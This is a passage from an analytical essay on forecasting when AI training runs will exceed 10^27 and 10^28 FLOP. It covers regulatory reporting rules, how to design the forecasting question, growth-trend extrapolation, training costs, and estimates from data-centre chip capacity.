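The European rules come closest to what a forecaster needs. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate a model's total training compute before the main pretraining run starts. If the total will pass 10^25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and must give the figure to two significant digits. The Commission has had power to enforce this since August 2026. Amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July did not change the duties on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.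 The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission therefore probably has a compute figure for Astra.

The public has no right to that number. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the Commission must also protect confidential business information, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. Providers give the AI Office more detailed documentation on request, including the computing resources used, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. An entry on the list would suggest that a model passed 10^25, but it wouldn't show whether the model passed a threshold a hundred times higher.

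Even if the figure a developer reports to the European Commission leaked, it might not settle a question about 10^27. The Commission allows an error of 30% in either direction, so a report of 9.4×10^26 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from 6.6×10^26 to 1.2×10^27. Its counting rules also differ from Epoch's. Developers should include the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Developers can leave out evaluations, exploratory research and the training of a larger model whose outputs they used to train a smaller one. OpenAI could therefore correctly report more than 10^27 to the Commission while Epoch's entry stayed below it.

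California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy one. The report must include the languages the model supports and a way to contact the company, but not the compute used to train it. A report that a company publishes expressly under this law implies, at most, that the model passed 10^26 operations. This is weak evidence because companies also publish similar documents voluntarily.

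A question can reasonably take its definitions from a law, but laws are a poor source of evidence for settling it, partly because the question may be annulled if the law is revoked. Metaculus annulled *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed in October 2023.

### A model question on a 10^28 FLOP run

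The indented passages below form one complete question, with the reason for each clause after it.

> What will be the highest estimate of training compute for any AI model released on or before 30 June 2028? The options are: below 10^27 FLOP; 10^27 to 3×10^27; 3×10^27 to 10^28; 10^28 to 3×10^28; 3×10^28 or more. A figure on a boundary belongs to the higher range.

Adding the probabilities of the top two ranges gives the probability of a 10^28 run, so the ranges still provide the forecast that a bare threshold would. If the final figure is 9.4×10^27, the scoring can reflect that a forecaster who favoured the range just above missed by only one range. The ranges create more boundaries for a figure to fall near, but each boundary matters less. Asking for the highest figure up to a date also means that the question doesn't have to be voided if an earlier model, such as Mythos 5, turns out to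 have been enormous, because that model's figure counts.

> A developer in any country counts, wherever its chips are. A model is released on the day its developer first lets outsiders use it, even if only selected customers have access. Access for testing alone does not count.

The question doesn't need to specify nationality or location, and each would add a fact to check. For a staggered release like Astra's, the rules have to define which day counts. The exception for testers follows SB 53, which doesn't treat access mainly for evaluation as deployment. Without this exception, an outside safety test could count as a release.

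> Training compute covers pretraining and all later training of the released model, plus the training of any earlier model whose weights it started from. It includes integer and floating-point operations at any precision, and the compute used to generate every attempt in reinforcement learning, including attempts the developer discards. It excludes separate experiments, abandoned runs, and the compute used by other models to generate training data.

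A failed run counts only if the released model started from its weights, which addresses a commenter's worry about a restarted GPT-5. Excluding the computation used to generate synthetic data is a judgment call. The European rule, which includes it, is arguably fairer, but outsiders have almost no way to estimate the amount.

> The outcome depends on the highest figure in Epoch AI's public database on 31 December 2028, excluding figures that Epoch rates Speculative. Epoch's figure stands even if Epoch counts some item differently. A model without a figure does not count, and later revisions do not change the outcome.

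Unlike RAND, this question gives Epoch's figures priority over the developers' own. Relying on one source keeps the counting rules consistent, and Epoch normally adopts a developer's figure anyway unless it looks implausible. The six months between the two dates are about twice what Epoch needed for Astra. The question excludes Speculative figures because the highest of many loose guesses is likely to be too high. Excluding models without a figure is the hardest choice to defend, since the largest run of 2028 may well be one of them. The alternative is a market with no practical deadline, such as one that closes in the year 9999.

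> If Epoch has stopped updating the database by then, three people with no stake in the answer will each make an estimate using the definition above, and they will publish the median by 31 March 2029. The three will be named when the question opens. If they publish nothing, the question is void.

A question that relies on experts to settle it should name them from the start, because "experts" is too vague when money or reputation depends on the answer. If developers disclose nothing, voiding the question is better than defaulting to the lowest range, because their silence is not evidence that their runs were small.

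Two people who prefer a simple bet can keep these rules and put a margin around 10^28. One pays if the estimate is 3×10^28 or more, the other pays if it is below 3.3×10^27, and in between they keep their stakes. If Epoch rates the estimate Confident, the winner would be on the right side of 10^28 at least 95% of the time. But the two limits are ninefold apart, or about 18 months of growth at the past rate of 4.3-fold a year, so the bet has a good chance of ending with no winner. Cutting the margin to a factor of two, with limits of 5×10^27 and 2×10^28, shortens the gap to about 11 months but allows up to a 15% chance that the wrong person gets paid.

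## Forecasting the date from past growth in training compute

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown quickly for more than a decade, so the simplest forecast assumes that it will keep growing at the same rate. This method, called trend extrapolation, requires the compute used in the largest run so far, the compute threshold to be reached, and the factor by which compute grows each year.

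years to threshold = ln(threshold ÷ current record) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

Suppose a forecaster used this in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 with an estimated 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at about 5x a year since 2020. The time to 10^27 FLOP is then

ln(10^27 ÷ 5×10^26) ÷ ln 5 = 0.693 ÷ 1.609 = 0.43 years,

or about five months, which gives December 2025. Epoch's 90% interval for the growth rate is 4x to 6x. At 6x a year the date is late November 2025, and at 4x it is January 2026. The whole range is about six weeks wide.

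There was no published estimate above 10^27 by the end of December 2025, and still none by the end of November 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out 14 months after Grok 4 with an estimate of 9.4×10^26, so the record had grown by about 1.7x a year. Growth of 5x a year would have taken it to about 3.3×10^27 by then. Even if the estimate for Astra is too low by a factor of three, the true figure would be 2.8×10^27, which is still below that.

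An unrecorded run may have crossed the threshold earlier, and Vladimir Nesov's rough estimate for Anthropic's Mythos 5 suggests that one did. If so, the forecast date was off by less than it appears from the public record. But the six-week interval would still have been far too narrow, given what anyone knew in July 2025.

### Why the interval was too narrow

The 4x to 6x interval is the uncertainty in an average over several years and many models. More data would narrow it but wouldn't make the next model easier to predict. Similarly, measuring thousands of ten-year-olds can give their average height to the millimetre, but a prediction of the next child's height can still be wrong by several centimetres.

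The record for training compute also rises in jumps. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra held it from December 2023 until February 2025, when Grok 3 raised it ninefold. Growth from GPT-4 to Grok 3 averaged 5x a year, exactly on trend. At that rate, the formula gives a doubling time of about five months, but it took nine months to double GPT-4's compute, 14 months to double Gemini 1.0 Ultra's and 19 months to double Grok 3's.

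This happens because a big jump is followed by a longer wait for the next record. If each record is nine times the last and growth averages 5x a year, new records come about 1.4 years apart. A threshold at twice the current record takes as long to cross as one at eight times the record, because the same jump crosses both. A forecaster in July 2025 who used the two earlier waits, of nine and 14 months, instead of the formula would have guessed a date between April and September 2026.

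A related mistake is to extrapolate from the record model, because Epoch fits its growth rate to the ten largest language models at each date, and the record is the highest of these. Grok 3's estimated training compute was seven times that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in the same month. Extrapolating from GPT-4.5 at 5x a year gives November 2026 for 10^27, eleven months later than extrapolating from Grok 4. The choice of starting model affected the forecast date much more than the choice between 4x and 6x annual growth.

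The forecast for the previous threshold, 10^26 FLOP, was also too early. Epoch AI projected that the top models would pass it in 2024 if compute kept growing 4x a year. Starting from Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the formula gives June 2024. Grok 3 passed the threshold eight months later, in February 2025.

Growth rates also change, and a short stretch of data can't rule out a recent change. When Epoch AI studied the trend in 2024, it estimated growth for notable models since February 2022 at 4.4x a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. Using that interval in the formula instead of 4x to 6x gives a range of October 2025 to March 2027 for reaching 10^27.

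### Adding scatter and a change of trend

Three adjustments make the July 2025 forecast more realistic.

The trend line should start below the current record, because the record rises in jumps. The two jumps between GPT-4 and Grok 3 were 2.4-fold and ninefold. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the smaller jump is the new record divided by about 1.5, and the midpoint of the larger is the new record divided by three. Dividing by two is a reasonable compromise, so the line starts at 2.5×10^26 FLOP instead of 5×10^26. At fivefold growth a year, it reaches 10^27 FLOP 0.86 years after July 2025 (ln 4 ÷ ln 5), which makes the central date May 2026.

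The forecast also has to allow for scatter around the trend. Grok 3 raised the compute record about ninefold, or a factor of three on either side of the jump's midpoint on a log scale. Treating a factor of three either way as a 90% interval gives a standard deviation of 0.67 in the natural logarithm of compute. At 5x a year, compute takes about eight months to grow by a factor of three, so the interval for the date becomes September 2025 to January 2027.

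A forecast should allow for a slowdown, because growth has slowed before. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, set a record for training compute in October 2017, and GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much in May 2020. That period covers about a fifth of the time between 2012 and July 2025, so the forecast can give a 20% chance to growth of only 1.5x a year.

If t is the number of years after July 2025 and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that the record has passed 10^27 is

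0.8 × Φ((1.61t − 1.39) ÷ 0.67) + 0.2 × Φ((0.41t − 1.39) ÷ 0.67).

The 1.61 and 0.41 are the logarithms of the two growth factors, and 1.39 is the logarithm of the fourfold distance to the threshold.

| Record above 10^27 by | Growth of 4x to 6x only | Lower start and scatter | Slowdown also possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 95% | 19% | 16% |
| July 2026 | nearly 100% | 63% | 52% |
| January 2027 | nearly 100% | 94% | 77% |
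| July 2028 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 88% |

With all three adjustments, the chance of no crossing by December 2026 is about 25%, so the record so far should not surprise a forecaster. The 90% interval now runs from about the end of September 2025 to early 2030. The late end is probably too late, since it assumes a slowdown lasting more than four years.

These adjustments are easy to choose once the outcome is known, so the better fit doesn't prove that the method works, although every number in them was available in July 2025. The chance of a slowdown is the hardest to defend because it comes from a single episode. It also matters most for estimating how late a run might be.

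Some changes in the trend can be foreseen. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects run length to reach its economic limit around 2027. Run length has grown about 1.4x a year, so if it stopped growing, compute growth would slow from 5x a year to roughly 3.6x, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

### How earlier growth rates held up

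The best-known early estimate of growth was much higher than 5x a year. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. It had risen 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI warned that past trends couldn't show how long this would last, but thought it "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". Greg Brockman went further in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, saying that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years.

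Carey (2018) replied within two months, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, that nobody could afford this growth in training compute for long. Chips were getting cheaper much more slowly than runs were growing, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. If costs kept rising at that rate, an experiment would cost $20 billion, roughly a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, within about four years. The US government could sustain the growth for about a year longer by spending 1% of GDP. Much better specialised chips might add another three or four years, which made ten years the outer limit.

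The trend ended long before training runs became unaffordable. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling of training compute between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 had cost $5 million to $12 million, about the same as AlphaGo Zero. Carey was right that the trend would end, and had called the dates upper bounds, but an argument from affordability can only give the latest possible date and doesn't help much in estimating the likely one.

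Lyzhov also thought that staying on trend in 2021 would have taken a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3. That looks too low, because if developers missed nine doublings, the gap was about 500-fold.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extrapolated the 3.4-month doubling in compute to see when it would become impossible. They concluded that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties made it unsustainable, and that a slowdown may already have begun. They were right about that trend, but compute kept growing 4x to 5x a year for another three years. The end of the 3.4-month doubling was therefore a poor guide to whether growth would stop.

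OpenAI found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, while Lyzhov found almost no growth. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, attributed the difference to small samples. OpenAI had used 15 systems, and Lyzhov had added seven. AlphaGo Zero also distorts both results, since OpenAI's series ends with it and Lyzhov's comparison starts with it. Epoch later left AlphaGo Zero out of its preferred fit because most of the system's compute went into simulating games. Including the AlphaGo systems lowers Epoch's estimate of growth after 2018 from 4.2x to 3.3x a year.

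Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. They separated out a group of very large models, starting with the original AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled only every ten months. The ten-month figure would have been the wrong choice for forecasting record runs, though it was the natural one. It came from just 16 models, and Sevilla and colleagues said the apparent slowdown might be noise.

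Epoch AI tripled the number of compute estimates for its 2024 study and concluded that training compute was growing 4x to 5x a year. It checked this rate by extrapolating from GPT-3 to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Growth of 4x a year gives 10^25 FLOP for that date, and 5x gives 3×10^25. The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is between the two. This was a weak test, because GPT-4 was in the data that produced the growth rate. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch got 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the largest ones, a much wider and less useful range.

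The table extends each growth rate to September 2026 and compares the result with Astra's estimate. The two projections based on Sevilla and colleagues start from 8×10^23 FLOP, where the trend line for large models ended in early 2022. Each of the others starts from a record set by the time of the study.

| Source of the growth rate | Doubling time or growth | Projection for September 2026 (FLOP) | Compared with Astra |
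|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 3.4 months | 4×10^32 | 460,000 times too high |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large models | 9.9 months | 4×10^25 | 25 times too low |
| Sevilla and colleagues, other models | 5.7 months | 6×10^26 | 1.5 times too low |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 4x to 5x a year | 2.3×10^27 to 4.1×10^27 | 2.4 to 4.4 times too high |

The best result in the table is partly due to luck. The projection with a 5.7-month doubling was too low by a factor of seven when Grok 3 came out, and looks accurate now only because the record has grown more slowly since then. Epoch's 4x to 5x was slightly too low in February 2025 and too high by September 2026. An error of a factor of two to four is respectable over nearly three years, and is about as large as the error in a good compute estimate, but it puts the forecast date off by seven months to a year.

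The slowdown has hardly changed the published growth rates. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for notable models had grown 4.4x a year since 2010, and Our World in Data put the figure at 4.3x in December 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives 5x a year for leading language models. A line fitted to many years of data moves very little when one year is slow. This stability is useful if the slow year was noise, but it makes forecasts misleading if the underlying trend has changed, perhaps because developers have shifted effort from bigger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning.

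The growth rate between record holders is therefore useful as well. The training compute record grew 4.6x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 5.0x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 3, and only 1.6x a year from Grok 3 to Astra. From GPT-4 to Astra overall, it grew 3.0x a year.

The difference in growth rate matters more for distant thresholds. Starting from Astra, the formula gives a date for 10^28 FLOP of February 2028 at 5x a year, autumn 2028 at 3x, and early 2031 at the 1.7x seen since Grok 4. The formula is no longer useful for 10^27, because at 5x a year the record should have passed that level in September 2026, two weeks after Astra's release.

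### Counting the models above a threshold

Regulators often care more about how many models will pass a threshold than about the first one to do so. In May 2025, Epoch AI used the same trend to project that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. It projected the compute of each year's largest run by multiplying the investment in the run's cluster by the computing power per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they were between 2010 and 2024, and counted those above the threshold.

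In Epoch's median case, compute grows 4.6x a year. The projected count of models at the start of 2027 is about 10 in a conservative scenario, where investment levels off and only one or two developers keep up, and about 80 in an aggressive one. Epoch also tested a simpler version of the forecast on past data, using models up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024. The predictions were off by five on average across four thresholds. An error of five is large when the true number is small, as it is for a threshold near the record for training compute.

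Kumar and Manning reached a similar figure with a different method in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected the total compute available for AI, assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and assumed that the largest model would take between 5% and 50% of each year's training total. Their median forecast was 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026, with a 90% interval from 12 to 38. For 10^27, they expected no models by the end of 2025 and two by the end of 2026, with an interval from zero to five.

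That forecast for 10^27 has done better than the simple formula, even though Kumar and Manning published it three months before Grok 4 came out. Their own test of the method is less convincing. Their intervals contained every count from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which included those counts.

The current number of models above 10^26 is uncertain. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had two models with estimates that high, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and Grok 4 and Astra bring the total to four. Our World in Data's chart allows a better guess. None of its top seven models is Anthropic's, so if Epoch still estimates Opus 4 at 1.5×10^26, all seven must be at or above that. Including Opus 4, at least eight models would then be above 10^26.

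Eight is a minimum, so it doesn't show that either projection was too high. But the two projections cover slightly different things from what a regulator would count. Both rely on models that have a compute estimate, and developers now disclose less, so the number of recorded models could stay well below 30 while the true number passes it.

### Trends in the cost of a run

Forecasters can extrapolate spending in the same way. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is a report on when transformative AI might become affordable. Cotra assumed that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars, and that spending would then double every two years. Cotra guessed that the largest unpublished run so far had cost $2 million to $8 million, so spending would have to grow about 2.6x to 3.5x a year until 2025,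 and 1.4x a year after that.

The 2025 figure has held up well. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP would take about 350 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost between $700 million and just over $1 billion at $2 to $3 an hour. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, comparing Cotra's dates with tournament forecasts, also note that hers refer to when a developer completes a run. The path should therefore be somewhat ahead of published models. The tournament's entrants did worse than Cotra, although they made their forecasts two years later and for an earlier date.

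In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval from 2.0x to 3.1x. Their main measure covers electricity and the share of the hardware's value that a run uses up, but not researchers' salaries, which made up 29% to 49% of the full development cost of the models they examined in detail. Epoch's summary, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *How Much Does It Cost to Train Frontier AI Models?*, projected that the largest runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

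With a few weeks left, training cost is about as close to this forecast's threshold as Astra's training compute is to 10^27. Renting the chips for a run of Astra's estimated size would cost roughly $0.8 billion to $1 billion, depending on the hourly price. Cottier and colleagues' measure would probably give a lower figure, because it excludes the cloud provider's profit.

The growth rate is easier to judge than the threshold. GPT-4's run took about 57 million A100-hours, which would cost $57 million to $114 million at $1 to $2 an hour. At these rough prices, the cost of the record run grew between 1.7x and 2.3x a year from GPT-4 to Astra. That whole range is below Cottier and colleagues' central estimate of 2.4x, though about half of it is within their interval. The shortfall is probably smaller than the one for compute, which grew 3x a year over the same period instead of the expected 4x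 to 5x.

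## Forecasting the date from chips, data centres and developers' plans

A bottom-up estimate works out how many chips a developer will have, how many it can spare for one model, and how long those would take to reach the threshold. Trend extrapolation, by contrast, gives a date whether or not any developer will have enough chips by then. Large data centres take a year or more to build and are visible in satellite images, so much of the evidence for a bottom-up estimate exists long before the run begins.

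### From chips to a release date

Chips differ in speed, so forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100 does about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a Grace Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s. The steps below forecast GPT-6 Astra as if it were the start of January 2026.

1. Count the chips at the site, or at several sites if the developer can link them. Epoch AI's table of data centres puts OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at about 250,000 H100-equivalents from late December 2025 until late May 2026. That is 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips.
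2. Subtract the chips that will run experiments or serve users. Perhaps 60% to 100% of the site is left for the run, with 80% as a middle value.
3. Multiply by the speed of each chip and by utilisation, which is usually 30% to 50%.
4. Multiply by the length of the run, perhaps four to six months.
5. Add the delay until release, which was about two months for Astra, counting from the end of pretraining.

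The middle values give

250,000 × 0.8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (1.3×10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.0×10^27 FLOP.

The total is about 5×10^26 if every input is at its low end and 1.9×10^27 if every input is at its high end. Epoch's later estimate of 9.4×10^26 is close to the middle. A five-month run starting in January ends in early June, which puts the release in early August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after a two-week pause in some of the training.

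These ranges are easier to choose now than they would have been in January. A forecaster would also have had to guess, without help from the chip count, that OpenAI would use Abilene for one very large model.

### When a run of 10^28 FLOP becomes feasible

At 40% utilisation, an H100-equivalent does about 3.5×10^19 FLOP a day, so a 10^28 FLOP training run takes roughly 290 million chip-days. A developer could do this in 100 days with 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or in nearly nine months with 1.1 million.

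A training run should last at most about nine months. If a developer has to finish by a fixed date, using the chips and algorithms available when the run starts, a longer run does more computation but has to start earlier, with worse ones. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year, the value of a run of L years is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35x, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

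Epoch's 90% interval for that limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. At 6x a year, the top of Epoch's range, the formula gives a limit of less than six months. Faster algorithmic progress therefore makes it harder to reach 10^28 FLOP by running the same chips for longer.

The capacities and dates in the table come from Epoch's list of sites. The table also includes an added estimate of how long a 10^28 FLOP run would take if it used the whole site from the listed date.

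| Site | Main user | H100-equivalents | Date | Days for 10^28 FLOP | Run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1.1 million | July 2026 | 263 | March 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1.0 million | November 2026 | 289 | August 2027 |
| Goodnight | Google DeepMind | 2.0 million | October 2027 | 145 | February 2028 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | not listed | 3.5 million | November 2027 | 83 | February 2028 |
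| Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 million | January 2028 | 78 | March 2028 |

The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but that growth is likely to pause between July 2026 and late 2027. Cottier writes in Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* that no site will have "meaningfully greater capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027". Epoch's list is consistent with this, since the next site with clearly more capacity is Goodnight, in October 2027. Cottier expects the trend to resume around the start of 2028, when Cedar Rapids and Hyperion are due.

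In early November 2026, Epoch AI still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks it second at 946 megawatts, behind Anthropic's New Carlisle site at about 1,037 and ahead of Abilene at 824. New Carlisle gets less computation from each megawatt, so a forecaster who estimates computation from power also needs to know which chips a site uses. The power figures are also rough. Epoch expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

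A 10^28 FLOP run could therefore end in about March 2027 at the earliest, with a release in May. That would require SpaceXAI to have given all of Colossus 2 to one model since July, although it shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. If the run used 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, it would take half as long and could already be over. There is no sign of such a run, but it can't be ruled out from the chip count.

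Linking sites makes little difference to the date. OpenAI uses two Microsoft sites, Fairwater Atlanta and Fairwater Wisconsin, which should together have about 1.6 million H100-equivalents from February 2027. A run using all of both sites would end in August, the same month as a run at Abilene. Transformer notes that training across several sites is less efficient, so the run would end somewhat later.

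Construction dates can slip. In December 2025, Lee expected that Fairwater Wisconsin would be able to do over 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027, nearly ten times as many as the largest existing site. Epoch now projects that Microsoft will complete Fairwater Wisconsin in the second quarter of 2028.

Sites that have only been announced are much less reliable. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, disputes the widely quoted claim that half of the American data centres planned for 2026 face delay or cancellation. It argues that almost none of the affected projects had begun construction, and that the underlying data are skewed towards speculative projects from inexperienced builders. Epoch includes a planned site only once construction has started, so its dates need a smaller allowance for delay, perhaps a few months.

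### Why a feasible run may not happen

The same calculation puts the earliest feasible date for a 10^27 FLOP training run in July 2025. Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older site, reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February of that year, and at 40% utilisation these would have needed 145 days to perform 10^27 FLOP. The company, then called xAI, released Grok 4 that July. The model set a record for training compute, but its estimated total is half of 10^27 FLOP.

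OpenAI did not train a 10^27 FLOP model in 2025 either, and Josh You told Transformer that doing so would have been "pretty irresponsible". He thought OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year, so the run would have used about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed chips for its researchers' experiments and for serving users, which by one estimate took 44% of its compute.

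That argument weakened quickly as OpenAI's supply of chips grew. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. A run on 200,000 H100s would have taken about half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2024, but only 11% at the end of 2025. You's forecast was that there would be no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. With less than a month left before 2027, no published estimate contradicts this forecast, though Nesov's rough figure for Mythos 5 does.

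OpenAI also had a cheaper way to improve its models. Epoch AI attributes this to the reasoning methods that researchers developed around September 2024. With these methods, tripling the compute for later training helped at least as much as tripling the compute for pretraining. A model could also reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could now do as well by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training.

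This explains why GPT-5 could be smaller than GPT-4.5 but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch says OpenAI didn't have time. Reinforcement learning on a bigger model is slower and needs more experiments, and OpenAI was short of good training tasks. It was also under pressure to release a model soon, because Anthropic's models were better at coding and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released that in August 2025.

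Epoch thought this saving was temporary. Compute for later training was growing perhaps tenfold every four months, so within about a year it would be a large part of the total, and developers would need bigger runs to make further gains. In September 2025 Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It added that shortages of data or training tasks might be harder to overcome than it expected.

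Epoch's prediction was right. According to Axios, OpenAI said Astra was its largest training run, which is better evidence than outside estimates. Epoch's figures make Astra about 15 times the size of GPT-4.5, but with Nesov's figure for GPT-4.5 the ratio is only 1.6, well within the error of either estimate. Epoch gave no date or probability, so the success is little evidence of its skill at timing. Epoch also expected training compute to return to its earlier growth trend, but it hasn't yet. The record for training compute has grown only 1.7x a year since Grok 4.

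### A likely date for 10^28 FLOP

The share of its chips that a developer gives to one run is a better guide to the likely date. Astra's 250,000 H100-equivalents were 14% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. This share is consistent with Epoch's report that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D). Epoch also reports that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs.

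A six-month run of 10^28 FLOP needs 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If that is again 14% of the fleet, the developer needs about 11 million in total. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's research, reports that the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, measured by computing power. If OpenAI's fleet grows at that rate from 1.74 million, the time needed is

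ln(11.2 ÷ 1.74) ÷ ln 3.3 = 1.56 years,

which means that the run can start in July 2027. It would end in January 2028, and OpenAI would release the model in March. Epoch's 90% interval for the growth rate, 2.7x to 4.1x, moves the release to between late December 2027 and July 2028.

OpenAI might do better than the average. Its fleet has roughly quadrupled in each of the last two years, and it has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. But none of the sites that Epoch lists for OpenAI will have 1.6 million H100-equivalents by July 2027, so the company would have to link sites or wait.

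The date depends more on the share of its fleet that OpenAI gives the run than on the growth rate. A share of 28% would bring the date forward by seven months, and a share of 7% would delay it by seven months. The estimate of this share is based on only one run, which is weak evidence for a figure that affects the date so much.

Nesov's projection uses a larger share and shorter runs. Nesov assumes that a leading company will have 3 to 4 gigawatts of its own computing capacity at the end of 2026 and 10 gigawatts a year later, and that it will use about 1 gigawatt to pretrain a 2027 model and 3 gigawatts to pretrain a 2028 model. With 8-bit arithmetic and the other assumptions behind the Mythos 5 estimate, this gives 6×10^27 FLOP for the 2027 model and 2×10^28 for the 2028 model. With 16-bit arithmetic, the figures halve to 3×10^27 and 10^28. None of these figures includes reinforcement learning.

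The time taken to reach 10^27 FLOP provides another rough check. Astra, whose estimated training compute is almost 10^27 FLOP, was released nearly 14 months after the earliest feasible date for the end of such a run. Adding the same lag to March 2027, the earliest feasible end date for a 10^28 FLOP run, gives May 2028. Spring 2028 is therefore a reasonable central date for the release of a 10^28 FLOP model. It also falls between the dates from trend extrapolation, which are February 2028 at 5x growth and autumn 2028 at 3x. The three bottom-up calculations share many inputs, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

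The supply of chips could bring the date forward or delay it. Data from Epoch AI suggest that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processor, were the main limits on output in 2025. The four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of each but only about 12% of the advanced processor dies, so more processor factories would not have raised output much. Output can still rise quickly. Shipments of Google's TPU chips through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That gave Google and its customers more computing power in three months than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

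None of these limits should stop growth at 10^28 FLOP. In a 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch concluded that runs of about 2×10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Electric power was the tightest constraint, followed by chip production, which would allow 9×10^29 FLOP. Nesov's path reaches 10^29 FLOP in 2030, about half of Epoch's limit. Training data may run short sooner. Nesov assumes 200 trillion tokens of usable data, but a 2028 model of the most efficient design would need about 900 trillion, so its developer would have to repeat data and make the model larger than otherwise. The shortage wouldn't prevent a run of 2×10^28 FLOP, but it would make the run less worth the money.

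### AI 2027's forecast of the largest runs

The best-known bottom-up forecast with dates appears in AI 2027, a story that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. By late 2025 in the story, the leading company, a fictional one called OpenBrain, has trained its newest public model, Agent-0, with 10^27 FLOP, and a successor called Agent-1 is on its way to 4×10^27.

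Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, explains where these numbers come from. Dean estimated the world's stock of AI chips during each run, the leading company's share of it, and the part of that share that goes into training. For Agent-1 the stock is 18 million H100-equivalents, the company's share is 9%, and 40% of that is for training, which leaves about 650,000. Eight months at 30% utilisation then gives

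650,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × (2.1×10^7 seconds) ≈ 4×10^27 FLOP.

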